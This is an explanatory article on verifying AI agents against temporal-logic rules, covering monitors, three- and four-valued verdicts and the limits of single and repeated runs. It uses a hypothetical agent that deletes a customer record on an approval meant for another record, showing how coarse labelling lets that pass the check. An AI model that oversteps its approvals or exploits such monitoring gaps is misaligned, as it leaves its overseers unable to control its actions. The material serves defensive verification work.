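# Checking AI agents against temporal-logic properties (LTL and CTL) and recording the evidence for each verdict

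## Runs, temporal formulas and verdicts

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about the order of events, such as that one thing never happens before another, that something is always true, or that something eventually happens. Computer scientists have used it to check programs since the late 1970s. In recent years they have also applied it to AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses a series of actions such as database queries, file operations and messages. Agents often go wrong in the order of their actions. For example, deleting a customer's record is a serious error unless the deletion has already been approved. If someone writes that rule as a formula, a program can check the agent's behaviour against it and return a verdict of satisfied, violated or, if the events so far don't settle the matter, inconclusive. Auditors will also want to know which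 events a verdict is based on, so researchers in a related area store each verdict with its evidence.

### Events, labels and an example

A run, or trace, is the ordered sequence of events an agent produces: messages, tool calls (requests to an outside program such as a database) and the results that come back. A monitor is a program that reads a run event by event and reports a verdict on whether it satisfies a rule. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) distinguishes the run, which may be infinite, from the "execution", the finite part that has happened so far. The distinction is needed because a rule applies to the whole run, but a monitor can read only the execution.

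The monitor also has no direct access to the events. It receives observations, which can be incomplete or wrong. For example, a logging service may drop a tool result, or two entries may arrive in the wrong order. A person or program must then decide which atomic propositions hold for each observation, a step called labelling. An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at one point of a run, such as "a deletion is called now".

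An example agent handles a customer's request to erase some data. Its run has six events. In a faulty variant, B, the approval is for a different record.

| Event | What happens | Label | Label in variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | The agent reads the request | none | none |
| e2 | It looks up record 17 | none | none |
| e3 | It asks for approval | none | none |
| e4 | An approval arrives | approve (record 17) | approve (record 12) |
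| e5 | The agent deletes record 17 | delete | delete |
| e6 | It notifies the customer | notice | notice |

The label at e3 is deliberately empty. A labeller that only searched for the word "approval" would mark e3 as well, and every later check would then count the request for approval as an approval.

An organisation might want three rules for this agent:

- P1, no deletion before an approval: (¬delete) W approve
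- P2, a notice follows every deletion: G(delete → F notice)
- P3, after any deletion it remains possible to restore the record: AG(delete → EF restore)

P1 and P2 are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which is used to specify what must hold along a single run. P3 is written in computation tree logic (CTL), which is used to specify what holds on all or some of the possible continuations.

### Linear temporal logic

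An LTL formula combines atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and with temporal operators. If w is a run e1, e2, e3 and so on, then w, i ⊨ φ means that the formula φ holds at position i of w. An atomic proposition holds at i if it is one of the labels of ei. The table gives the temporal operators.

| Operator | In words | w, i ⊨ the formula exactly when |
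|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ holds at the next event | w, i+1 ⊨ φ |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later event | w, k ⊨ φ for some k ≥ i |
| G φ (always) | φ holds now and at every later event | w, k ⊨ φ for every k ≥ i |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ comes sooner or later, and φ holds at every event before it | for some k ≥ i, w, k ⊨ ψ, and w, j ⊨ φ for every j with i ≤ j < k |
| φ W ψ (weak until) | as for U, except that ψ may never come, and then φ holds for ever | w, i ⊨ φ U ψ or w, i ⊨ G φ |
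| O φ (once) | φ held at some earlier event | w, k ⊨ φ for some k < i |
| φ S ψ (since) | ψ held at some earlier event, and φ at every event between then and now | for some k < i, w, k ⊨ ψ, and w, j ⊨ φ for every j with k < j < i |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the run's first event. The definitions of "once" and "since" follow *Runtime Verification of Agent Properties*, by Costantini, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, and exclude the present moment. Many other authors include it, and the choice can change a verdict, as an example below shows.

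On the ordinary run, P1 is satisfied at e4 because an approval has occurred with no deletion before it, and nothing the agent does afterwards can change that. If no approval ever arrives and the agent deletes nothing, the run still satisfies P1 because the formula uses weak until (W). With U instead, that run would violate the rule. Under P2, the deletion at e5 requires a later notice, and the notice at e6 meets that requirement. A monitor that follows the run live still has no final verdict on P2 at e6, because the agent might later delete another record without notifying anyone.

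The checker needs a convention for how to treat the end of a finished run. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and interpret formulas over finite traces, so "eventually" means "at the last event or earlier". Under that reading, the complete log satisfies P2, and a log that stopped at e5 would violate it. The older literature mostly assumes infinite runs and extends a finite run by repeating its final state forever. For a run made of events, it is safer to add empty events instead, because repeating e6 forever would mean an endless series of notices.

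Both formulas have well-known shapes. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue of reusable formulas, lists P1's shape as "precedence" and P2's as "response". The catalogue was developed because people who can say what they want in English often cannot write it in logic. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, describe a lift that may pass a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors there. Expressing this rule in LTL takes five nested untils. They collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, covering hardware protocols, avionics, databases and more, and found that 92% fitted one of their patterns. Their collection predates language-model agents by two decades, but it suggests that a small set of formula shapes can cover most specifications.

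### Safety and liveness

P1 is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. Every run that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. If a deletion comes before any approval, nothing the agent does later can make the run satisfy P1. P2 is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies a liveness property. After any number of unannounced deletions, an agent could still satisfy P2 by sending a notice and deleting nothing more.

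Many useful rules combine safety and liveness. The strong version of P1, (¬delete) U approve, is equivalent to P1 (the safety part) together with F approve (the liveness part). The term "safety property" has also loosened over time. Dantas and colleagues use it for any temporal formula that a plan ought to satisfy, which would include P2. The narrower sense is the useful one for monitoring because it identifies the rules whose violation shows up at a definite event.

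### Why variant B passes P1

In variant B the agent deletes record 17 using an approval for record 12. P1 is still satisfied, because the labelling reduces e4 to the proposition "approve", without the record number, and an approval did come before the deletion. Dwyer and colleagues note in their entry on precedence that the pattern does not guarantee a one-to-one match between enabling events and the events they enable. P1 is weaker still, because after the first approval the agent could delete a thousand records without violating it.

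The repair is first-order temporal logic, which can refer to data as well as to order. Let approve(r) and delete(r) mean an approval and a deletion of record r. The rule becomes

∀r. (¬delete(r)) W approve(r)

or, in words, for every record r, no deletion of r before an approval of r. In variant B, put 17 for r: delete(17) is true at e5, approve(17) is true nowhere before it, and the verdict is violated. With 12 for r the rule holds, since the agent never deletes record 12. On the ordinary run the rule holds for both.

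The past-time operators give the same rule in a form that is often easier to monitor, because the monitor can settle each deletion by looking back:

G ∀r. (delete(r) → O approve(r))

If an operator restores record 17 and the agent deletes it again, the old approval still satisfies O approve(r). Replacing O approve(r) with (¬delete(r)) S approve(r) makes every deletion require a fresh approval, because the new formula holds only if r was approved earlier and not deleted between that approval and now. This works only if "since" is defined to exclude the present. Otherwise, the deletion being checked would itself make ¬delete(r) false, and every deletion would violate the rule.

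Binding the data requires more memory and more labelling work. A monitor for P1 needs to store only one bit, which records whether an approval has arrived. The first-order version needs that bit for every record, and the number of records may have no limit. The labelling step must also extract the right record number from each approval. If the approval is a sentence in an email, an extraction error could let variant B go undetected again.

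### Computation tree logic

P3 concerns what could happen, so it needs more than one run. The standard setting comes from *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986). A model consists of a finite set of states, a relation R that gives the possible steps from one state to the next, and a labelling that assigns to each state the atomic propositions true there. Every state must have at least one successor. A path is an infinite sequence of states, each reached from the one before by a step in R. All the paths from a given state form an infinite tree, which gives computation tree logic (CTL) its name.

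CTL puts a path quantifier, A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path"), directly in front of each temporal operator. The pairs hold at a state s under these conditions:

| Pair | In words | s ⊨ the formula exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| AX φ | φ holds after every possible next step | t ⊨ φ for every t with (s, t) in R |
| EX φ | φ holds after some possible next step | t ⊨ φ for some t with (s, t) in R |
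| A[φ U ψ] | on every path, φ holds until ψ does, and ψ does come | on every path s₀, s₁, … with s₀ = s there is an i with sᵢ ⊨ ψ and sⱼ ⊨ φ for every j < i |
| E[φ U ψ] | the same, on at least one path | on some such path there is such an i |
| AF φ | φ is inevitable | s ⊨ A[true U φ] |
| EF φ | φ is possible | s ⊨ E[true U φ] |
| AG φ | φ holds in every reachable state | s ⊨ ¬EF ¬φ |
| EG φ | on some path φ holds throughout | s ⊨ ¬AF ¬φ |

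P3 therefore means that from every reachable state where a deletion has just taken place, some path leads to a state in which an operator restores the record. The path only has to exist, so P3 can hold even if nobody restores the record in a given run.

CTL can also state the other two rules. P2 becomes AG(delete → AF notice). P1 uses the weak until from the CTL half of the Specification Patterns catalogue and becomes ¬E[¬approve U (delete ∧ ¬approve)], which means that no path reaches a deletion without passing through an approval.

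### What each logic cannot state

No LTL formula is equivalent to P3. Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, use a two-state model to prove this for the simpler formula EF p, and adding a third state for the deletion extends the proof to P3.

No LTL formula, read as a claim about all runs, is equivalent to P3. In a system with a backup, the agent deletes the record in state s₀ and moves to an idle state s₁. It can stay in s₁ for ever, or the system can move to s₂, where an operator restores the record. A second system has no backup and is the same except that it lacks s₂. P3 holds in the first system and fails in the second. An LTL formula equivalent to P3 would hold on every run of the first system. The second system's only run, a deletion followed by endless idling, is also a run of the first, so the formula would hold in the second system too, even though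 P3 fails there.

Events e1 to e6 are identical whether or not a backup exists, so an auditor cannot tell from that log whether the agent respected P3.

CTL cannot express every LTL property either. The LTL formula F G ¬delete means that from some point on the agent makes no more deletions, and Emerson and Halpern show that no CTL formula expresses this property for all runs. The obvious candidate, AF AG ¬delete, is stricter because it requires every run to reach a state from which no deletion is possible. Suppose an agent waits in an idle state, may make a single deletion at any time, and never deletes again after that. Every run satisfies F G ¬delete because it contains at most one deletion. But AF AG ¬delete is false, because a deletion remains possible at every moment of the run where the agent idles forever. The proof rules out all other CTL formulas by building two series of models,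 one in which the property holds and one in which it fails. For any given length, there is a model in each series such that no CTL formula up to that length can distinguish the two.

A related gap matters more in practice. Clarke and colleagues point out that CTL cannot restrict a claim to fair runs, such as those on which a lossy channel does not lose every message forever. Without such a restriction, P2 fails in any realistic model, because the model includes a run on which the mail server never delivers. They left the formulas unchanged and redefined A and E to range over fair runs only.

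CTL*, which Emerson and Halpern define in the same paper, lets A or E stand before any LTL formula and so covers both logics. They advise using whichever part of it suits the job. They consider linear time generally adequate for verifying an existing program, where one wants a property to hold on all runs, and branching time necessary where alternatives must exist, as in P3.

### Three modes of checking

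One way to check a formula is model checking, in which a program exhaustively examines a model of all possible runs. The algorithm of Clarke and colleagues does this for CTL by labelling each state with the parts of the formula that hold there, shortest parts first. For P3, it marks the states where a restoration takes place, then works backwards along the steps and marks every state from which one of those can be reached. EF restore holds in all the marked states. Next it marks the states where delete → EF restore holds, and a final backward search determines whether the agent can reach a state without that second mark. The time needed grows in proportion to the length of the formula multiplied by the total number of states and steps. In 1986 the method handled several hundred states in seconds. For LTL, the usual method is to build an automaton, a simple abstract machine, that accepts exactly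 the runs that break the rule, and then search for a run of the model that the automaton accepts. With either method, a failed check can produce a counterexample, which is a run or part of the model that shows the fault.

Online monitoring checks a run while it is happening. The monitor reads events one at a time, should not need to store the whole history, and can raise an alarm while there is still time to act. In variant B, a monitor for the first-order rule can save record 17 if it receives the call at e5 before the database executes it. Offline monitoring checks a recorded run. The checker can move back and forth through the entire log, but it runs too late to save record 17.

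Leucker and Schallhart compare model checking with monitoring. Model checking covers every run, but someone has to build the model first, the number of states tends to explode, and the real system may behave differently from its model. A monitor works on the real system and can treat it as a black box. Checking whether one given run obeys the rule is also computationally easier than checking whether all runs do. However, a monitor provides no information about runs that did not occur, so it cannot check P3 unless it also has a model.

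Checking an agent's plan is usually closer to a replay than to model checking, though both happen before the agent acts. A plan is one predicted run, so passing the check shows nothing about what the agent will do if a tool returns something unexpected at step three.

### From programs to agents

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal logic as a basis for reasoning about software. Earlier work on correctness had dealt with programs that take an input, compute and halt, whereas an operating system is meant to run indefinitely. Pnueli described an execution as a sequence of states and singled out two kinds of claim about it, invariance (a property holds throughout) and eventuality (if one situation arises, another will follow). The main example of eventuality, that the system eventually grants every request, has the same form as P2. Pnueli adapted the formal system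 from a tense logic, which philosophers had devised to handle past and future in ordinary reasoning. The paper's notion of a system included programs that drive robots.

Leslie Lamport attended a seminar on Pnueli's logic at Stanford around 1978 and recalls, in a note on his paper *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, having been sure that the logic was "some kind of abstract nonsense". The seminar led to that paper, which compares linear and branching time. Its title refers to the difference between them. Along a single run, "not never" and "sometime" mean the same thing. In a tree they differ, because ¬AG ¬p means only that p is possible, while AF p means that p is inevitable. Lamport concluded that linear time was the better choice for concurrent programs, and Emerson and Halpern disputed this conclusion.

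CTL dates from a 1981 workshop, whose proceedings contain Clarke and Emerson (1982), *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*. CTL added the until operator to a slightly older branching-time logic, as Emerson and Halpern (1985) explain in *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time*.

Researchers applied these tools to software agents long before language models could query databases. One line of work dealt with agents built from explicit rules. Costantini and colleagues started from METATEM, a language whose rules have the form "if this held in the past, then do that in future", and used similar rules to check logic-programming agents as they ran. A typical rule forbids an agent from dropping a goal before achieving it or reaching its deadline. When a rule fails, the agent may revise its own knowledge. They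 checked agents at run time because an agent that learns keeps changing, and one cannot repeat a full verification each time it learns something new. Their proposal was largely a design that they had not fully implemented.

Other work added operators for knowledge to temporal logic. In the logics that Raimondi surveys in *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification*, an agent knows φ in a state if φ is true in every state that the agent cannot distinguish from that one. The model checker MCMAS, first released in 2004, verifies CTL formulas extended with such operators. A formula could require, for example, that the agent never deletes record 17 without knowing that an approval for it exists, which is stricter than requiring the approval to exist.

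Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, worked with agents that have explicit beliefs, goals and plans. They checked that the agent never believes something bad is happening, whatever combination of perceptions it receives. They chose this over proving that nothing bad ever happens, because such a proof depends on hidden assumptions in a model of the physical world. For some programming languages, they could check the agent's actual program instead of a separate model, though this was slower. The guarantee covers the agent's decisions but not their effects. An agent in variant B that misread the approval and believed it was for record 17 would pass.

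All of this relied on agents whose rules or beliefs a checker could list and explore. A language model has no such list. It generates plans stochastically, and Dantas and colleagues observe that these plans may be open-ended. Checking a language-model agent therefore requires either building a simplified model of it and justifying the simplification, or working from the plans, tool calls and logs it produces.

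## Theory: what one run can prove or refute

A log often covers only the beginning of a run, so anyone checking an LTL formula against it has to decide when that beginning is enough to prove or refute the formula, and what to report when it isn't.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, answered with a three-valued semantics. For a finite beginning u and a formula φ, the verdict is

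- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- violated, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- inconclusive, otherwise

The verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are final because nothing the agent does later can change them. The beginning of a run is called a good prefix if it guarantees that the property is satisfied, and a bad prefix if it guarantees a violation. Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two values would be misleading. For example, at e1 in the example run, neither an approval nor a deletion has happened, but a two-valued monitor for P1 (no deletion before an approval) would still have to report true or false.

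"Every continuation" includes continuations that the agent could never produce. An agent with no deletion tool cannot violate P1, but the monitor's verdict stays inconclusive until an approval arrives because the monitor has no information about the agent's tools.

When the verdicts on a formula's parts are inconclusive, a monitor cannot always compute the verdict on the whole formula from them. Before the first event, F notice and F ¬notice are both inconclusive, but "F notice or F ¬notice" is already satisfied, because any event either is a notice or isn't. "F notice or F ¬approve" also has two inconclusive parts, but is itself inconclusive. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, recover a part-by-part definition by combining sets of runs instead of verdicts. They assign each formula two sets, the runs that definitely satisfy it and the runs that definitely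 violate it. They checked their proofs by computer.

### Building the monitor

Bauer and colleagues turn any LTL formula φ into a monitor in six steps.

1. Write down φ and its negation. For P1, the negation is (¬approve) U (delete ∧ ¬approve).
2. Translate each formula into a Büchi automaton. This is a machine with finitely many states that reads an infinite run and accepts it if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often.
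3. For every state, check whether the automaton could accept any infinite run at all from there. This is the emptiness check, and it takes time proportional to the size of the automaton.
4. Reuse the same states and steps to read finite beginnings. The new automaton accepts a beginning if it can end in a state that passed the emptiness check, which means that some continuation satisfies the formula in question.
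5. Make each automaton deterministic, so that it has exactly one current state after each event. The standard method uses sets of the old states as the new states.
6. Run the two automata side by side, as a product, and merge states that behave identically. If the automaton for φ rejects the beginning, the verdict is violated. If the automaton for ¬φ rejects it, the verdict is satisfied. If both accept, the verdict is inconclusive.

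The automaton for P1 needs two states. It stays in q0 while events carry neither label, moves to q1 on an approval and stays there. It has no step for a deletion without an approval. The automaton for the negation stays in r0 while events carry neither label, moves to r1 on a deletion without an approval, and has no step for an approval. All four states pass the emptiness check. Both automata are deterministic apart from the missing steps, so step 5 only adds a "dead" state for those. The product behaves as follows on the ordinary run.

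| Event | Automaton for P1 | Automaton for the negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1, e2, e3 (no label) | q0 | r0 | inconclusive |
| e4 (approve) | q1 | dead | satisfied |
| e5 (delete) | q1 | dead | satisfied |
| e6 (notice) | q1 | dead | satisfied |

If no approval arrived at e4, the deletion at e5 would send the first automaton to its dead state and the second to r1, and the verdict would be "violated".

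The strong version of P1, which uses U instead of W, produces the same monitor. The two formulas differ only on runs that wait forever, and no finite prefix is enough to establish that a run will wait forever.

The emptiness check makes no difference for P1, but it matters when rules conflict. Suppose one rule requires an eventual notice and another forbids all notices. An automaton for both rules could keep reading events forever, even though no permitted notice can ever occur. The check detects that the automaton can never accept, so the monitor reports a violation before the agent acts.

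Steps 2 and 5 can each increase the size exponentially, so the monitor for a formula of length n may need on the order of 2^(2^n) states. Bauer and colleagues cite a proof that some formulas require doubly exponential size. Their implementation avoids the second increase by keeping the nondeterministic automata and tracking the set of states each could currently be in. The worst case also seems to be rare. In the journal version of the paper, they built monitors for the LTL formulas in Dwyer and colleagues' collection, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

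Another method, formula progression, rewrites the formula after each event. P1 is equivalent to approve ∨ (¬delete ∧ X P1), so an unlabelled event leaves P1 unchanged, an approval turns it into "true" and an unapproved deletion turns it into "false". Amjad and colleagues proved that progression gives the same verdicts as the three-valued semantics, provided that the program recognises every formula that has become trivially true or false. That recognition is computationally hard. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adventures in Monitorability* that a method for generating monitors with the earliest possible verdicts could also decide whether a formula is satisfiable. For the class of formulas they studied, this problem is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists generally believe that such problems take exponential time in the worst case. A simplifier that does less computation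 may miss some trivial formulas and so report some verdicts late.

The first-order version of P1 needs one copy of this monitor per record. On the ordinary run, the copy for record 17 reports "satisfied" at e4, but the verdict on the whole rule remains inconclusive because the agent might still delete another record without approval. A monitor can report a violation of this rule, as in variant B, but can never confirm that the rule is satisfied.

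### Rules that never receive a final verdict

Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if, after every finite beginning of a run, some further events would lead to a final verdict. P2, which requires a notice after every deletion, is not monitorable, because no finite sequence of events can prove or refute it.

To prove it, let u be any finite beginning. If a notice and then only empty events follow u, the run satisfies P2, because the notice comes after every deletion in u. If a deletion and then only empty events follow u, the run violates P2. So u is neither a good prefix nor a bad one, and since u could be any finite beginning, none gives a final verdict. Amjad and colleagues give essentially the same proof for "every request eventually receives an acknowledgement".

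Two changes to P2 make violations detectable. One is to set a deadline:

G(delete → X(notice ∨ X notice))

This requires a notice within two events of each deletion. A deletion followed by two events without a notice is a bad prefix, so a monitor can report the violation at the second of those events. It can never report "satisfied", because after any prefix that meets the deadline, the agent could still delete a record and send no notice. The monitor needs only four states: no notice due, notice due within two events, notice due at the next event, and violated. After several deletions, it only has to track the earliest deadline, because a notice that meets that deadline also meets the later ones.

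The deadline is measured in events, not minutes, so an agent that makes three quick database queries after a deletion breaks the rule even if it sends its notice within a second. For deadlines in clock time, Bauer and colleagues extend their construction to a timed version of LTL. This monitor is more complicated, partly because the logic can refer to the time until a future event, which a live monitor can't yet measure.

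The other change is to tie the notice to the end of the task. If the agent's software logs an event "end" when it closes a case, the rule can be

G(delete → (¬end) W notice)

or, in words, after a deletion the agent does not close the case before sending a notice. This needs no numerical deadline, and a violation shows at the "end" event. It can't catch an agent that leaves the case open forever.

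Both repairs turn P2 into a safety property, and all safety properties are monitorable. Bauer and colleagues show that, contrary to common belief, some non-safety properties are monitorable too. Their example is the formula ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p. For an agent, p could mean that it is waiting, q that it is reading a file, and r that it hands the task back to a person. The rule then requires the agent either to do nothing but wait and read until it hands the task back, or to wait forever. Handing the task back satisfies the rule at once, and a deletion before that violates it at once, so a final verdict always remains possible. But the monitor stays inconclusive both for an agent that waits forever, which satisfies the rule, and for one that reads forever, which violates it. Years of inconclusive verdicts are therefore weak evidence that an agent satisfies a rule of this kind. They are stronger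 evidence for a safety property, because any violation would have shown up at a definite event.

Other authors use "monitorable" in weaker or stronger senses, which Amjad and colleagues arrange in a hierarchy.

| Sense | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one beginning gives a final verdict | X approve ∨ G F notice |
| Bauer and colleagues | A final verdict is still possible after every beginning | P1 |
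| Strong | Every infinite run gives a final verdict at some point | An approval arrives within the first ten events |

In the weak example, the monitor reaches a final verdict if the second event is an approval, but after any other second event it never can. A property is strongly monitorable only if every run has a finite beginning that confirms or refutes it. P1 is not strongly monitorable because an agent that waits forever never gets a final verdict.

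### When the log ends

The three-valued semantics assumes that another event will always come. If an agent deletes record 17 at e5 and then shuts down, the monitor for the deadline rule waits for two events that never arrive, and its last output is "inconclusive". An auditor who knows that the run is over would want a more informative verdict.

Finite-trace semantics, usually called LTLf, gives a definite verdict by treating the log as the complete run, as Dantas and colleagues do with plans. Perotti and Boella (2013) describe such a monitor in *RuleRunner technical report*. While events arrive, it marks unsettled parts of the formula as undecided. At an end marker, it turns an undecided "eventually" into false and an undecided "always" into true, so the final verdict is either true or false. Its last state also shows which parts of the formula were true or false, which helps explain the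 verdict.

The "next" operator has two versions on a finite log, because the last event has no successor. Strong next makes X φ false at the last event, and weak next makes it true. On infinite runs the two are identical. On a log that stops at e5, the deadline rule fails with strong next and holds with weak next. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether an agent that stopped before its deadline has broken it, and choose the operator accordingly.

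A finite-trace verdict is reliable only if the log is complete. If the log stops at e5 but the agent sent its notice a second later, the verdict "violated" on P2 is wrong for the actual run. The four-valued semantics RV-LTL, which Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart also proposed, distinguishes verdicts that later events could change from final ones. It gives "satisfied" or "violated" when the three-valued semantics does. Otherwise, it applies the finite-trace semantics and gives "presumably satisfied" or "presumably violated".

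| Rule and last event of the log | Three-valued | Finite-trace | Four-valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, e3 | inconclusive | satisfied | presumably satisfied |
| P1, e4 | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| P2, e5 | inconclusive | violated | presumably violated |
| P2, e6 | inconclusive | satisfied | presumably satisfied |
| Deadline rule with strong next, e5 | inconclusive | violated | presumably violated |
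| Deadline rule with weak next, e5 | inconclusive | satisfied | presumably satisfied |

"Presumably" describes what the verdict would be if the run stopped at this event, not what the agent will probably do next. Amjad and colleagues criticise the four-valued semantics for this. Their example is a light that flashes on and off forever, with the rule that it must be on infinitely often. The light satisfies the rule, but the reported verdict changes with every flash because it depends only on the last event. P2 has the same weakness, since its verdict alternates if an agent alternates deletions and notices. "Presumably violated" is still useful for P2 if one reads it as "a notice is currently owed".

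Amjad and colleagues also state that a safety property can never be presumably violated. That is true of P1, but the deadline rule with strong next is a counterexample. The rule is a safety property on infinite runs, but under the four-valued semantics it is presumably violated on a log that ends at e5. With weak next, their statement holds for this rule too.

### CTL rules and a single run

All these semantics concern LTL. A CTL formula describes what the system could do. One run shows only what the system did, but that is sometimes enough to decide the formula. If an operator restores a record during the run, then EF restore ("a restoration is possible") was true when the run began. If the agent makes an unapproved deletion, then AG ¬(unapproved deletion) is false.

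A monitor that treats the system as a black box cannot reach the opposite verdicts. Suppose such a monitor refutes EF restore after a beginning u that contains no restoration. We can add one step to the system that produced u, from its initial state to a new state where an operator restores the record. EF restore is true of the enlarged system, but that system can still produce u, so the monitor would refute EF restore there too. Therefore, no correct black-box monitor can refute EF restore. Since AG p means the same as ¬EF ¬p, no correct black-box monitor can confirm AG p either.

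| Formula | Can one run confirm it? | Can one run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| EF p | yes, by reaching p | no |
| AG p | no | yes, by reaching a state where p is false |
| AF p | only if p holds at the start | no |
| EG p | no | only if p is false at the start |
| P3: AG(delete → EF restore) | no | no |

AF p requires every run to eventually reach p, so one run that reaches p doesn't prove it. A run that hasn't reached p yet doesn't refute it either, because it might still do so.

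P3 combines both difficulties. No run can refute it, because if every state of the system had an added step to a state where an operator restores the record, the same log would still be possible and P3 would be true. No run can confirm it either, because if the system had an added branch at the start, on which the agent deletes a record and then nothing else ever happens, the same log would still be possible and P3 would be false. If the agent deletes record 17 and an operator later restores it, the log proves that restoration was possible on that occasion. It doesn't prove that restoration would be possible after the next deletion, or if the agent had taken a different route.

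Aceto and colleagues describe exactly which branching-time properties a monitor can check. They use Hennessy-Milner logic with recursion, which can express every LTL and CTL property. Its two basic operators are [a]φ, which means "after every possible a-step, φ holds", and ⟨a⟩φ, which means "some a-step leads to a state where φ holds". Recursion extends these to "always" and "eventually".

A monitor can detect all violations of a formula built from true, false, [a], "and" and the recursion that expresses "always", such as the rule against unapproved deletions. It can detect all satisfactions of a formula built from true, false, ⟨a⟩, "or" and the recursion that expresses "eventually", such as EF restore. Conversely, if a finite-state monitor detects every violation of a property without false alarms, the property is equivalent to a formula of the first kind. The same holds for satisfactions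 and formulas of the second kind.

No correct monitor for a branching-time property can report "satisfied" on some runs and "violated" on others. If it did, some system could produce both kinds of run, and the monitor would give contradictory verdicts on that system. An LTL monitor can report both because each verdict applies only to the run it observed. For example, the monitor for P1 can correctly report "satisfied" on Monday's run and "violated" on Tuesday's.

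### Repeated runs

An agent is easy to restart, so an auditor might hope to get around these limits by running it many times. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) studies what a monitor gains from several runs of the same system. The monitor collects the relevant beginnings of runs in a history, and a separate set of rules determines whether the history as a whole shows a violation.

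Several runs can refute some rules with "or" that one run cannot. Suppose an organisation wants no agent that can start by opening the payments tool and can also start by opening the customer database. The rule is "it cannot start with payments, or it cannot start with the database". One run cannot refute this rule, because the agent can open only one tool first. Two runs can refute it if the agent starts with payments in one and with the database in the other.

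Two runs provide weaker evidence if they differ only after a shared step. For example, both runs might read a request, then one opens payments and the other opens the database. They refute the rule "after reading a request, at most one of these tools is available" only if reading always leads to the same state. Otherwise, reading may have led to a state with access to payments in the first run and a different state with access to the database in the second. Achilleos and colleagues therefore allow "or" only after deterministic steps, which lead to equivalent states every time. If the internal steps that the monitor records are also deterministic, it can detect every violation of the rules in this larger class, and no rule outside the class has such a monitor.

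They also give a minimum number of runs needed to expose a violation. A simple rule with one "or" needs at least two runs, and a simple rule with two "or"s needs at least three, provided that different runs have to show the different parts of the violation. The formula does not give a maximum. They describe systems that all violate one recursive rule with a single "or" but need three or four runs to expose, and the series continues to higher numbers. The monitor is passive, so many runs may pass before the agent happens to do the relevant thing.

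Repeated runs do not remove the basic limit. Achilleos and colleagues prove that no finite set of runs can refute "the system can do a". The argument is the same as for EF restore, since a system with the missing step added can still produce every run in the set. Repeated runs cannot settle P3 for the same reason. Even if a thousand logs contain no restoration, an operator could have been able to restore every record.

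Achilleos and colleagues apply their theory to programs that exchange messages, not to language-model agents. Whether an agent meets the determinism condition depends on what differs between its runs. Random sampling of the model's output does not by itself violate the condition. If two runs have exactly the same context, model and environment up to some point, they are in the same state, and different next actions are real alternatives from that state. The condition fails if the first run deleted a record that the second needed, if the agent has a memory that the log omits, or if the provider updated the model between the runs. It can also fail if two runs have the same labels but contain different messages, because the agent may respond to the difference.

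Repeated runs can provide a statistical bound. Suppose that 300 independent runs under the same conditions contain no unapproved deletion. If the probability of one were 1% or more per run, the chance of seeing none would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can then say, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below 1% per run under those conditions. This may be enough for many purposes, but AG is a claim about all possible runs, so even a deletion with a probability of one in a million would make it false.

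More information about the system helps more than extra runs. Earlier work by Aceto and colleagues, summarised by Achilleos and colleagues, adds log entries about steps the system could have taken at a given state. For P3, the database could log at each deletion whether a usable backup exists. The auditor can then replace P3 with G(delete → backup), an ordinary safety property that a single run can violate. The difficult part is then making sure the label "backup" is accurate. If the database reports a corrupt backup as usable, the agent passes the check but nobody can restore the record. The other way to answer a CTL question is to build a model and check it, as some researchers do with agents' plans.

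### Rules that compare runs

Some important rules are not about any single run or any single state. "The secret does not influence the output" means that if the secret changes and everything else stays the same, the output stays the same too. Such a rule is a hyperproperty, which is a property of a set of runs. HyperLTL expresses hyperproperties by adding "for all runs" and "for some run" to LTL. For two runs π and π′ that may contain different secrets, the rule can be

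∀π ∀π′. (same output) W (different public input)

In words, the outputs of any two runs agree at every position until their public inputs differ. Violating this rule takes two runs, because a single run's output always agrees with itself. Suppose an agent receives the same request twice, once with a medical note in the customer's file and once without. If its replies differ, the two logs together refute the rule. No finite set of logs confirms it, because the replies in the next pair might differ.

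The wording of the formula affects whether a monitor can report a violation from finite logs. A monitor could never report one for the natural-seeming formula "if the public inputs always agree, then the outputs always agree", because the public inputs might still differ at some later event and make the condition false.

A language model samples its words at random, so its replies may differ even when the secret is the same. Two different replies then violate the formula without showing that the secret had any influence. One remedy is to use the same random choices in both runs. Another is to compare how often each reply occurs with and without the secret, which gives a statistical result rather than a temporal-logic verdict.

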